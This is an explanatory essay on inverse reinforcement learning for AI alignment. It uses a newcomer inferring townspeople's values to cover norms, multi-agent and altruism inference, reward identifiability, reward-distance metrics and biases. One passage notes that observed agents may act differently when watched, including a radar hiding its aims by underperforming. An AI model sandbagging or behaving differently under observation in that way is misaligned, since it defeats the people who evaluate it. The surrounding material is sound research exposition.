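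One example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might keep the steps that make an arrow fly and drop the rest, which would break the community's rules. One man makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and shafts of 2.3 metres. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the village.

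Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help a group because they let people see whether their neighbours enforce rules. In their simulations, members of a group of 100 meet in pairs. When an important rule is at stake, a member gains 1 if the bystander punishes violations and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers. When a silly rule is at stake, the member gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander punishes violations.

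Suppose 60% of the group are punishers, and a member holds this estimate only as firmly as if he had met two people. If the next person he meets is a non-punisher, which has a 40% chance, his estimate falls to 40% and staying looks like a mistake. If nine out of ten encounters involve silly rules, he meets about ten people for each important encounter. After ten people, there is only a 17% chance that his estimate is below one half.

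The simulations support this. With nine silly encounters for every important one, about 75% of the groups whose members had become unsure of each other survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with few silly rules had lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, people did better to leave, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. This holds only if silly rules take little effort to keep up. In groups whose members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules that took a lot of effort only drove people away. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn to enforce and obey rules by reinforcement.

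The newcomer benefits in the same way as the members. She may never see a theft on the square, but if residents correct each other's hats every day, she soon learns that they enforce their rules. She still has to tell the important rules from the silly ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an observer who doesn't will expect a dress code to be as common elsewhere as a speed limit. If she can't obey every rule at once, she will also cut back on all of them equally, though she should keep the important ones and drop the silly ones.

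### Should a newcomer learn norms instead of preferences?

Since norms and tastes are so hard to separate, perhaps the newcomer should learn only the norms. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy everybody's preferences. Preferences change over time, other people partly shape them, and there may be no common scale for comparing them between people. Norms are easier to learn because an agent needs only a limited set of constraints. People who want different things can also often agree on norms.

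*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats preferences as products of social life. On this view, an observer who uses IRL to find fixed preferences is looking for the wrong kind of thing. For example, no fixed preference explains why a man plays rock music one year and electronic music the next. The observer could reply that his reward depends on his age or the people he is with, but she would then have to know which circumstances matter.

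The main objection to learning only norms is that they don't settle new cases. Suppose an old man feels faint and the rim of the fountain is the nearest seat. The newcomer has never seen this happen, and the rule against sitting there, as she knows it, has no exceptions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues that anyone who follows rules needs a procedure for applying them to particular cases. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer serve its purpose once the emergency is over. The paper proposes asking what the people affected would agree to, which the newcomer can't answer without knowing what they care about. Norms also leave most everyday choices open, such as which of the three stalls to choose.

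Tan and colleagues accept much of this. Where no actual agreement covers a case, they suggest following norms that people would agree to, and they expect an assistant to keep learning what its user wants. They also acknowledge that some norms are oppressive, so a rule isn't justified just because everybody obeys it. The newcomer can keep out of trouble for a while by knowing only the norms, but to judge when a norm shouldn't apply, or whether the town would be better off without it, she also needs to know the rewards.

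### When lunch depends on the queue

Residents also respond to each other without any rule, for instance when they avoid a queue. Suppose waiting reduces the value of a lunch by the share of the town that eats at the same stall, so that A is worth $1.0 - p(A)$, B is worth $0.7 - p(B)$ and C is worth $0.2 - p(C)$. If everyone is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$, the shares have to satisfy

$$p(a) \propto \exp\big(2\,[R(a) - p(a)]\big).$$

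The solution is 48% for A, 34% for B and 18% for C, compared with 57%, 31% and 12% when nobody has to wait.

A newcomer who analyses one resident at a time, treating the others as a fixed part of the environment, infers gaps of 0.17 and 0.50 from these shares, when the true gaps are 0.3 and 0.8. Her estimates reproduce today's visits exactly, but if A hires enough cooks to end its queue, she won't predict that customers will move there. If she knows how much residents dislike waiting, she can correct the estimates by adding the difference in queues. For A and B this is $0.48 - 0.34 = 0.14$, which brings the gap back to about 0.3. If people instead like company, she overrates the popular stall.

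*Mean-field IRL* applies this reasoning to large populations. The observer doesn't model how each resident responds to every other. She assumes that each responds to the distribution $\mu$ of the whole crowd over places and actions, and that one person is too small to change it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a;\mu)\big), \qquad \mu = \text{the distribution that results if everybody follows } \pi.$$

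She measures $\mu$ by watching the square, then looks for a reward under which the best response to that crowd produces the same crowd again. The calculation is no harder for a million people than for a thousand, but it treats people as interchangeable, or at best as interchangeable within a few types. If the crowd is the same every day, she can't tell how much of A's value comes from its food and how much from its queue.

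In small groups the observer has to consider what each agent expects particular others to do. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, average the value of agent $i$'s action over its beliefs $\mu_i$ about what the others will do:

$$\bar{Q}_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \mu_i}\big[Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big],$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for everybody else's actions. They estimate these beliefs from how the others actually behave. In one simulation, two agents had to cover two landmarks between them. The inferred rewards showed that once one agent was close to a landmark, the other landmark became more attractive to its partner. An observer who studied either agent alone might have concluded that its tastes kept changing.

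Zhang and colleagues also studied pairs of mice that got a reward only when both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on where they were in the arena, and the followers' on being close to their partner. Followers may like company, or they may want only the food and stay close because they have learned that their partner chooses the zone. Zhang and colleagues note that different rewards can explain the same behaviour in such games, and they had only five pairs.

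### Separating self-interest from concern for others

A resident may also respond to other people because he cares how they fare. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent an *intrinsic reward* $r_i$, which is what it wants for itself, and an altruism level $\lambda_i$. In a group, agent $i$ acts on

$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i\,\bar{r}_{-i},$$

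where $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average intrinsic reward of the group's other members.

An agent with $\lambda_i = 0$ is selfish. One with $\lambda_i = 1$ cares as much about the average of the others as about itself, and one with a negative $\lambda_i$ is willing to accept a loss to harm them.

Suppose stall A has one portion left, and Ann reaches it just ahead of Ben. She takes it on 45% of such days and otherwise goes to B. With $\beta = 2$, taking the portion is worth 0.1 less to her than going to B. The newcomer can't tell from these days alone whether she likes B's food slightly better or prefers A's but sometimes leaves the portion for Ben, who would otherwise have to eat at C and lose 0.8.

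On other days the person behind Ann is Cara, who would lose only 0.1, and Ann takes the portion 62% of the time. Now taking it is worth 0.25 more to her than going to B. If $g$ is how much Ann prefers A's food for herself,

$$g - 0.8\lambda = -0.1, \qquad g - 0.1\lambda = 0.25,$$

so $\lambda = 0.5$ and $g = 0.3$. Ann prefers A's food, and she counts somebody else's loss half as much as her own.

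Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. They assume that each agent follows the Boltzmann formula given how the others behave, and that the observer knows $\beta$ and every agent's policy exactly. If she sees each agent in two groups, and the groups differ enough in how they change the consequences of its actions, she can determine every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. When the groups are pairs, three agents who take turns pairing up are sufficient. Seeing each agent in only one group is not enough in general, even for an observer who already knows every altruism level.

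They tested this on random three-player games with 512 states, measuring error on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when it saw four different groups and 0.352 when it saw the same amount of behaviour from a single group. A second method, which assumed that the agents followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, did well even with one group: its error was 0.059, compared with 0.040 for several. The simulated agents did follow that formula, so this method may have done well because of an assumption that people wouldn't satisfy.

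In a simulated kitchen, three slightly spiteful cooks worked in pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred what each cook wanted for himself, then replaced one of them with a program that could be set to any level of altruism. Although it had learned only from spiteful cooks, the program helped its partner almost as much as one given the true rewards. With a rival method that used data from only one pair, turning up the altruism didn't help the partner and sometimes left him worse off. That method hadn't separated the partner's spite from what he wanted for himself, so the altruistic program pursued the wrong goals.

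The newcomer should question two assumptions behind this separation. The first is that the agents know what the others want, so Ann has to know that Ben would hate to eat at C. The second is that each agent has the same altruism level towards everybody. If Ben is Ann's brother and Cara is a stranger, Ann may care about his lunch and not at all about Cara's. The newcomer would then have two equations and three unknowns, and the figures of 0.5 and 0.3 would no longer follow.

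## Using different circumstances to identify and test the reward

The newcomer could separate Ann's taste in food from her concern for others only because the person queuing behind her changed. Watching more people can't replace such a change. If a million residents all face the same options with the same consequences, the newcomer can learn their choice probabilities almost perfectly, but many reward functions will still fit those probabilities equally well.

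### Two rewards, one behaviour

On the square, today's lunch doesn't change tomorrow's options, so with independent residents only the level and scale of the reward were left undetermined. Much more is undetermined when actions affect later options. Suppose a resident wakes up each day either in the town or at the harbour, and either stays or walks to the other place. His discount factor is 0.5, and his true reward is $R$.

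| | $R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in town | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walk to the harbour | 0 | 2 |
| Stay at the harbour | 2 | 0 |
| Walk back to town | 0 | −4 |

Under $R$ he likes being at the harbour, and staying there for ever is worth $2 + 1 + 0.5 + \ldots = 4$. From town, walking there is worth $0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$, while waiting a day first is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$. Under $R'$ he enjoys the walk, gets nothing from the harbour and hates leaving it, but walking there is still worth 2 and waiting a day first is still worth 1.5. At the harbour, staying is worth 3 more than leaving under both rewards. A Boltzmann-rational resident would therefore behave the same way under $R$ and $R'$, whatever his $\beta$.

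$R'$ comes from $R$ by potential shaping, with a potential $\Phi$ of 0 in town and 4 at the harbour:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole path, what the formula adds on arriving in a state it takes away again on the next step, so that only the first term remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every plan that starts from the same place loses the same amount, so no comparison between plans changes.

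Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a theorem by Cao and colleagues that a single environment leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. In a town with 20 places, that leaves 20 undetermined numbers, even if the observer knows the residents' policy perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same result to both econometrics and machine learning. Richer feedback doesn't necessarily help. According to *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward undetermined in another, and lessons can carry over from one environment to a second but not back.

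The free numbers start to matter when circumstances change. Suppose a landslide closes the harbour road, and anyone who sets out from town ends up back there. Under $R$, the resident stays in town for a reward of 0.5 a day. A newcomer who had settled on the $R'$ column would expect him to set out every morning, because it gives the walk a reward of 2. She could avoid this mistake if she knew the reward for each outcome separately, since the shaping formula gives 0 for setting out and ending up in town. But she has never seen anyone do that, so she can't know whether he enjoys the walk or the arrival.

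Economists often fix the free numbers by assumption. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) does this by setting the average reward in each state under some chosen policy, and describes such *normalisations* as standard. This gives the observer a single reward but adds no evidence. If the newcomer assumed that staying put is worth 0 everywhere, she would get 1 for the walk to the harbour and −3.5 for the walk back. These values reproduce today's behaviour exactly but wrongly imply that he would set out every morning after the landslide.

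### What a second environment adds

An impatient resident would help the newcomer tell $R$ from $R'$. With a discount factor of 0.1, he gives little weight to the days he would spend at the harbour, so under the true reward $R$, staying in town is worth 0.56 to him and walking to the harbour only 0.22. Under $R'$ he values the walk itself, so he would still go, since walking is worth 2 and waiting a day 0.7. If the newcomer initially finds $R$ and $R'$ equally plausible, watching a million patient residents leaves her at 50% for each. Seeing an impatient resident with $\beta = 2$ stay in town one morning raises her probability for $R$ to 91%, provided she knows how impatient he is.

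Rolland and colleagues give the general condition. Two agents share a reward but act under different transition probabilities, different discount factors, or both. Each is Boltzmann-rational in the version that also values keeping one's choices varied. The observer knows their policies, their environments and the value of $\beta$, which fixes the scale. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when agent $i$ takes action $a$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. Then the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if and only if

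$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|\mathcal{A}|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|\mathcal{A}|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

The left half of the matrix maps a potential to a change in reward that leaves the agent's behavior in the first environment the same, and the right half does this for the second environment. A wrong reward can fit both agents only if it differs from the true one by a change that affects neither agent's behavior. Adding a constant everywhere is always such a change, and it is the only one if the matrix has rank $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$.

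For the patient and the impatient resident, the matrix has four rows and four columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.9 \\ 1 & -0.5 & 1 & -0.1 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two rows are for staying and the last two for walking. The rank is 3, which is $2 \times 2 - 1$, so the condition holds. With two patient residents, the right half would repeat the left and the rank would be 2, so the condition would fail.

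It can also fail for two very different towns. Suppose the states are dry and wet days, and the actions are eating at A and eating at B. Lunch doesn't affect the weather, so the rows for A and B are identical and the rank is 2, even if one town is in a desert and the other in a rainforest. We can't tell whether people like rain, because adding 5 to the value of every lunch on wet days wouldn't change what anybody does. Rolland and colleagues call a variable *exogenous* if neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the state affects how it changes. They prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, the reward can't be identified from any number of agents in any number of environments.

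### Knowing enough for the next town

The newcomer may not need to know whether people like rain. If she wants to predict lunches in a third town with yet another climate, any reward that fits the first two towns will do. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments *generalise* to a third if every reward compatible with the first two leads to optimal behaviour in the third. They give an exact test for this too. Write $M_{12}$ for the matrix above and $M_{123}$ for the larger one that also requires the reward to agree with the third environment. Generalisation holds if and only if

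$$\operatorname{rank}(M_{12}) = \operatorname{rank}(M_{123}) - |\mathcal{S}|.$$

For a third climate, both sides equal 2. But suppose that in the third town, anyone who eats at A gets a seat under its canopy the next day, so that day is dry for them whatever the weather. The right-hand side then rises to 3 and the condition fails, because the choice between A and B now depends on how much people prefer dry days, which residents of the first two towns had no chance to show.

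In one of Rolland and colleagues' simulations, an agent crosses a grid while a wind of random direction pushes it. The wind is exogenous, so the reward stayed unidentified however many agents they observed. But after four agents with different wind patterns, further agents added no information, and the inferred reward led to optimal behaviour under other wind patterns. They also simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. Here the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, so observation alone could not identify the reward, but the inferred reward still carried over to an economy with far more volatile productivity. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could recover the three weights exactly.

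The rank condition is an all-or-nothing test that assumes perfect knowledge of behaviour. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how badly it can mislead an observer with limited data. Their example has a good state with a reward of 1 and a bad state with a reward of 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. In the second, one action in the bad state has a slight effect, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. But agents in these environments behave almost identically whether they want the good state or the bad one, so an observer could infer a reward with the sign reversed. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent that followed the reversed reward would lose about 4.81, nearly as much as the good state provides in five periods.

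Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring how different two environments are by an angle. With limited data, the rewards that fit one environment form roughly a thick line. Two such lines overlap in a small patch if they cross at a wide angle, but in a long strip if they are nearly parallel, and the true reward could be anywhere in the overlap. The error bound is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the two sets of rewards once constants are set aside. The bound is about 90 times larger at 6 degrees than at 60. In a simulation with one agent in a north wind and another in an east wind, stronger winds made the environments more different, and the inferred reward transferred better. A single environment can be enough if the new one is close to it, and they bound the loss in that case too.

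Errors also grow when a reward learned in one environment is used in another. The obvious method is to estimate the reward first and then plan with it, which carries any error in the estimate into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the estimation and planning problems together, which removes the largest part of the error's effect on the plan. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with their analysis.

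### Whom to watch next

The newcomer should therefore look for residents whose situations differ. Somebody who uses a wheelchair weighs distance against food differently, as does somebody with a tenth of the usual lunch money or a visitor who leaves tomorrow. She can also wait for circumstances to change. Rolland and colleagues point out that observing one agent in a changing environment works as well as observing several agents in different ones, as long as the agent adapts and the reward stays the same. She may learn more from a road closure or a wet month than from watching another hundred residents. The people she watches needn't be especially good at getting what they want. One of the guarantees that Kim and colleagues prove for imperfect demonstrators requires only that together they cover enough of the possible situations and actions, even if none of them is near-optimal.

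An observer who can arrange the circumstances can do better still. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environment in which an expert will act before each demonstration. She picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward she is still unsure of. In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing this way was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn was after 100. The observer often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders about evenly, so she learns that he doesn't care about any of the squares he can reach.

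Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the available environments reveals, so more watching doesn't reduce it. The newcomer should therefore list the choices that nobody in the town faces and, for those, keep considering every reward that her evidence allows.

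Suppose she has to plan a resident's days while the harbour road is closed, and she still gives $R$ and $R'$ 50% each. Setting out is worth 0 or 2 to him, an average of 1, so under Ramachandran and Amir's rule she should send him out every morning. This is the right decision given her evidence, but it depends entirely on her prior. If she could find out which reward is true, he would get 0.5 or 2, an average of 1.25, so asking him first would be worth up to 0.25 a day. After she has seen the impatient resident stay in town, setting out averages only 0.19, and she should leave the patient resident where he is.

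Her list will be longest if she can do things that the residents can't. No resident can afford to buy every meal at A before noon, so the fact that nobody does it is no evidence of whether they would mind if a rich newcomer did. The same goes for diverting the river or working without sleep. A reward function fitted to the residents will still assign these actions a number, because it assigns one to every action. That number may come from her prior, her normalisation or the way she chose to describe the options, and it will look the same as the well-supported numbers.

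### Testing the result

She should test a reward before relying on it, and different tests can detect different errors. Suppose that she has wrongly settled on $R'$, and that residents start in town and always take their best option.

| Test of $R'$ | Road open | Road closed |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which it predicts a new resident correctly | 100% | 0% |
| EPIC distance from $R$ (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
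| STARC distance from $R$ (0 to 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Reward lost by planning with it | 0 | 1, all there is to gain |

The usual test is to predict the behaviour of people whose records she didn't use. It catches a reward that fits the quirks of particular residents, but every reward that shaping can produce from the true one also passes. A more demanding test is to hold back some circumstances. For example, she could fit the reward to the months when the road was open and use it to predict behaviour in the month when it was closed. This test covers only circumstances that somebody has been in, because it needs real behaviour to compare with the predictions, which the donation game in the culture study lacked. A failure also doesn't show what went wrong. On the first morning after the landslide, residents who hadn't heard about it would set out for the harbour, as $R'$ implies, even though their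 reward is $R$.

In simulations the true reward is known, so researchers can measure how far the inferred one is from it. Simply subtracting one from the other would count twice the true reward as a large error, though it leads to the same behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares several distances that first remove such harmless differences. *EPIC*, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the effect of potential shaping by adjusting each reward for the average reward in the states before and after it. It then converts the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The averages run over all combinations of state, action and next state, including ones that can't occur. EPIC therefore gives a positive distance between $R$ and $R'$ even while the road is open and both lead to the same behaviour. That distance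 is misleading for that environment, but after the landslide the two rewards do lead to different behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues' own distances use the actual transition probabilities. One version replaces each reward by

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. It then scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are. A *STARC* distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that it limits the worst possible regret from above and below, which EPIC doesn't do for regret as they define it. In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

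That accuracy holds only for the environment in which the researcher calculates the distance. $R'$ is at distance 0 from $R$ with the road open and at the largest possible distance with it closed, so anyone who plans to use a reward elsewhere has to calculate the distance there. Estimates can also be poor. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, when the true distance was 0. Noise had inflated all the estimates, although four altered rewards were still ranked correctly.

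The most direct test is to train a policy on the inferred reward and measure its regret under the true one. Regret is usually what matters in the end. But training can take a lot of computation, and if the policy does badly, either the reward is wrong or the training failed. Regret can also be low when the inferred reward is wrong, if the error doesn't change the best action in the places tested. Measuring regret or reward distance requires knowing the true reward, so a newcomer among real people has to rely mainly on predictions and on what the residents tell her.

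### When copying is enough

Copying experienced residents is enough while the newcomer shares their tastes and circumstances, and it can still work after some changes. Rawat and Rust note that a model that only summarises behaviour can predict the effect of a new policy if similar policies have varied enough in the past. For example, if the harbour road closes every winter, the newcomer can look up what people did last winter.

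Copying can also lead to more than habits. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners that do not infer what anyone wants. Each learner searched a walled grid for rewards of different sizes, for ten rounds beside an expert and then ten alone. Some learners tended to move towards the expert, while others added a small bonus to the value of any action they saw the expert take. Half of each group also built a map of where actions lead and used it to plan.

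While the expert was there, all of these learners did better than the best solitary learner. In most types of learner, the values assigned to actions also became more like the expert's, as did the planners' maps. After the expert left, those that had followed it without a map did much worse, even worse than solitary learners without a map. The planners still did well, including when the researchers swapped two rewards or moved the starting points. So a newcomer can gain a useful sense of what is worth doing without working out anyone's goals.

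However, she would need to eat the food herself. Keßler and colleagues' learners received their own rewards throughout, which corrected whatever they had picked up from the expert. An observer on a bench gets no such correction. The researchers never changed the walls or included a learner that infers the expert's reward, so the simulations don't show whether inference would have done better.

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, did compare the two, with demonstrators who want different things. Their method describes everybody's reward by the same learned features and gives each agent its own weights, as in the models of a divided crowd. For each demonstrator $k$ it also learns $\psi_k(s,a)$, the discounted total of each feature that he will collect if he takes action $a$ and carries on in his usual way. A learner with weights $w$ of its own can then work out what each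 demonstrator's way of life would be worth to it, and choose

$$a = \arg\max_a \max_k\; \psi_k(s,a)^\top w,$$

where its own policy is also among the candidates.

In a driving simulator, pure imitation learned fastest when the other cars had the same goal as the learner. When the other cars stood still, imitation failed badly, while Filos and colleagues' method did about as well as learning alone. When the other drivers had varied goals, Filos and colleagues' method did best. Its advantage was large when goals changed: after seeing some agents collect red coins and others green ones, it needed one round of experience to master new combinations, such as collecting red and avoiding green, while an imitation method needed up to 100.

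Inferring rewards from demonstrations alone, without the learner acting for itself, had a more modest advantage. Filos and colleagues trained agents on the inferred rewards and compared their scores with those of agents trained on the true rewards. The agents trained on inferred rewards reached 92% of the full score at a roundabout, where direct copying reached 81%, and 77% in the coin game, where copying reached 69%. In a more complex game, copying was slightly ahead, at 37% to 35%. The copying methods had an extra advantage, because they were given the task each demonstration was for. When predicting other drivers' actions in records set aside for testing, inference alone and copying were both right a little over 80% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 95% when the learner could also drive and collect rewards itself.

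All these tests gave agents new goals in familiar surroundings. Villin and colleagues tested inference in surroundings that work differently, with mixed results. They measured the worst loss over 1,000 unfamiliar environments after 100 demonstrations. When all the demonstrations came from a single environment, inferring the reward was worse than plain copying, with a loss of 0.244 compared with 0.200. With demonstrations from ten varied environments, the loss from inference was 0.196 if the observer took the environments in turn and 0.126 if she chose them for what they would reveal. A method that imitates experts across several environments had a loss of 0.245.

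If everyone the newcomer has watched lived under the same conditions, a reward function inferred from their behavior may serve her no better in a new place than copying them would, and it will look more trustworthy than it is. Inference is worth the effort when she has watched people in different situations and must act in one that none of them has faced. If only she can take a certain action, she has nobody to copy, so how well she can judge that action depends on how varied those situations were.

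## When actions and cares come apart

A resident smokes every day, wishes he could stop and regrets each cigarette. Evans and colleagues use such a person to show that a model can predict behaviour well and still fail to identify what someone values. With a reward function that treats cigarettes as something he wants, the newcomer could correctly predict his smoking in the town, at the harbour and in the next town. Checking those predictions against his behaviour wouldn't reveal an error in the assumption that his behaviour follows from what he cares about.

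### Five causes and the signs they leave

A second resident smokes because he believes it does little harm, and would stop if he knew better. An observer who assumes he knows the risks will infer that he cares little about his health. New information reveals the false belief by changing his behaviour. He quits the week after hearing a doctor talk about the risks, though cigarettes taste the same to him as before. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system that had learned this man's values should help him smoke before he learns the risks, and leaves the question open.

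Biases and habits can affect a whole town in the same way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. From the purchases alone, an observer would conclude that people with different numbers have different tastes. The observer can detect the bias by noticing that the choice varies with something that can't matter to the person choosing. An interruption can reveal a habit. If a man who has eaten at C since his schooldays doesn't go back after it shuts for a month, the newcomer should doubt that he liked the food.

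Evans and colleagues model weakness of will with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, \$100 now beats \$110 tomorrow, because $110/2 = 55$. But viewed from today, \$110 in 31 days beats \$100 in 30, because $110/32 \approx 3.44$ and $100/31 \approx 3.23$. Somebody with these preferences plans to wait, then changes his mind when the day comes. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer road that avoids the shop. Alice could have gone to a slightly nearer branch of the same doughnut chain, which suggests she didn't set out to buy doughnuts, and Beth's detour makes sense only if she wants to avoid temptation. An observer who only counts visits will miss this evidence and infer that Alice prefers doughnuts.

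Evans and colleagues showed their model three trips by one person, who ended two of them at the doughnut chain and took Beth's detour on the third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% chose the café, which is too close to an even split to show much. The sign is also unconvincing without some background. The 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café and knew that the walker had accurate information rated temptation as the best explanation. Without that background, people more often suggested a false belief or a liking for one particular branch.

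An observer who recognises that a person has changed their mind must still decide which preferences to serve. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests using the earlier preferences if the person gave in to temptation, and the later ones if circumstances such as illness or parenthood changed what the person wanted.

Some residents have no real choice. Suppose a landlord owns stall C and expects his tenants to eat there. They do so because they care about keeping their homes, but an observer who doesn't know about the landlord will infer that they like C's food best. She can discover her mistake by watching tenants who move out. If they switch to stall A the same week, and neighbours who rent from somebody else never ate at C, the tenants weren't eating there for the food.

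Finally, residents may act differently when they know the newcomer is watching. If the council will use her notebook to decide which stall gets a larger pitch, a man whose sister runs B may eat there whenever the newcomer is on the bench. She will infer that he prefers B, unless she learns that he goes to A when he thinks nobody is recording. Krishnamurthy considers how a radar that adapts to its targets could similarly hide its aims from an observer by acting less intelligently than it can. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) looks for ways to learn people's preferences in which they do best by answering honestly. For example, the newcomer could promise each resident a free meal at whichever stall he seems to like best, so that anyone who misled her would get a meal he likes less.

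### Mistakes that a crowd shares

Suppose the newcomer estimates the gap between A and B from each resident's history and averages the results. Each estimate has a *bias* $b$, the average error that all residents have in common, and a *variance* $\sigma^2$, which measures how much the estimates scatter. If the residents act independently, the average over $M$ of them has an expected squared error of

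$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

Now suppose everybody has heard a false rumour that A's cook waters down the soup, and values A at 0.2 less than it is worth. With $b = 0.2$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the squared error is 1.04 for one resident, $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$ for 25, and 0.0401 for 10,000. Adding residents reduces the random scatter but not the error caused by the rumour. Twenty-five residents who had never heard the rumour would give a squared error of 0.04, slightly less than the 10,000 who had.

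The large crowd also makes the newcomer overconfident. With 10,000 residents, her estimate has a standard error of 0.01, so she would put the gap at 0.10, give or take 0.02, when it is really 0.30. If the rumour had shifted the gap against A by 0.4 instead, she would be almost certain that B was better. The residents' agreement shows only that they don't differ much, since they would also agree if they were all wrong in the same way.

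Watching many people therefore corrects for slips, bad luck with particular meals and mistaken beliefs that vary from person to person, but not for a rumour that reaches everyone, a bias built into human judgement or the influence of a landlord who owns half the town. Copying also reduces the number of independent judgements. The newcomer's best chance of noticing a shared error is to find people who don't share it. If only half the town had heard the rumour, the two halves would differ by 0.2 on average, and she could ask why, though the comparison wouldn't show which half was right.

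### One behaviour, any values

To correct for errors, the newcomer needs to know how residents turn what they value into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the *planner*. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy $\dot\pi$, and a pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with it if

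$$p(R) = \dot\pi.$$

Suppose a resident eats at A, except on days when the cook at C calls out his name, when he goes to C. The newcomer might well think that he prefers A and finds it hard to refuse. But each row of this table predicts exactly the same visits:

| How he turns values into actions | Value of A and C when nobody calls | Value of A and C when the cook calls |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the better stall, but always goes if called | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 and 0.2 |
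| Does the same whatever he values | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Always takes the better stall | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Always takes the worse stall | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 |
| Takes the worse stall, but always goes if called | −1.0 and −0.2 | −1.0 and −0.2 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle rows degenerate. In the second row the man is indifferent to everything, in the third he never makes a mistake, and in the fourth everything he does is a mistake. The last row reverses both the sensible planner and the sensible reward, and the two reversals cancel. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

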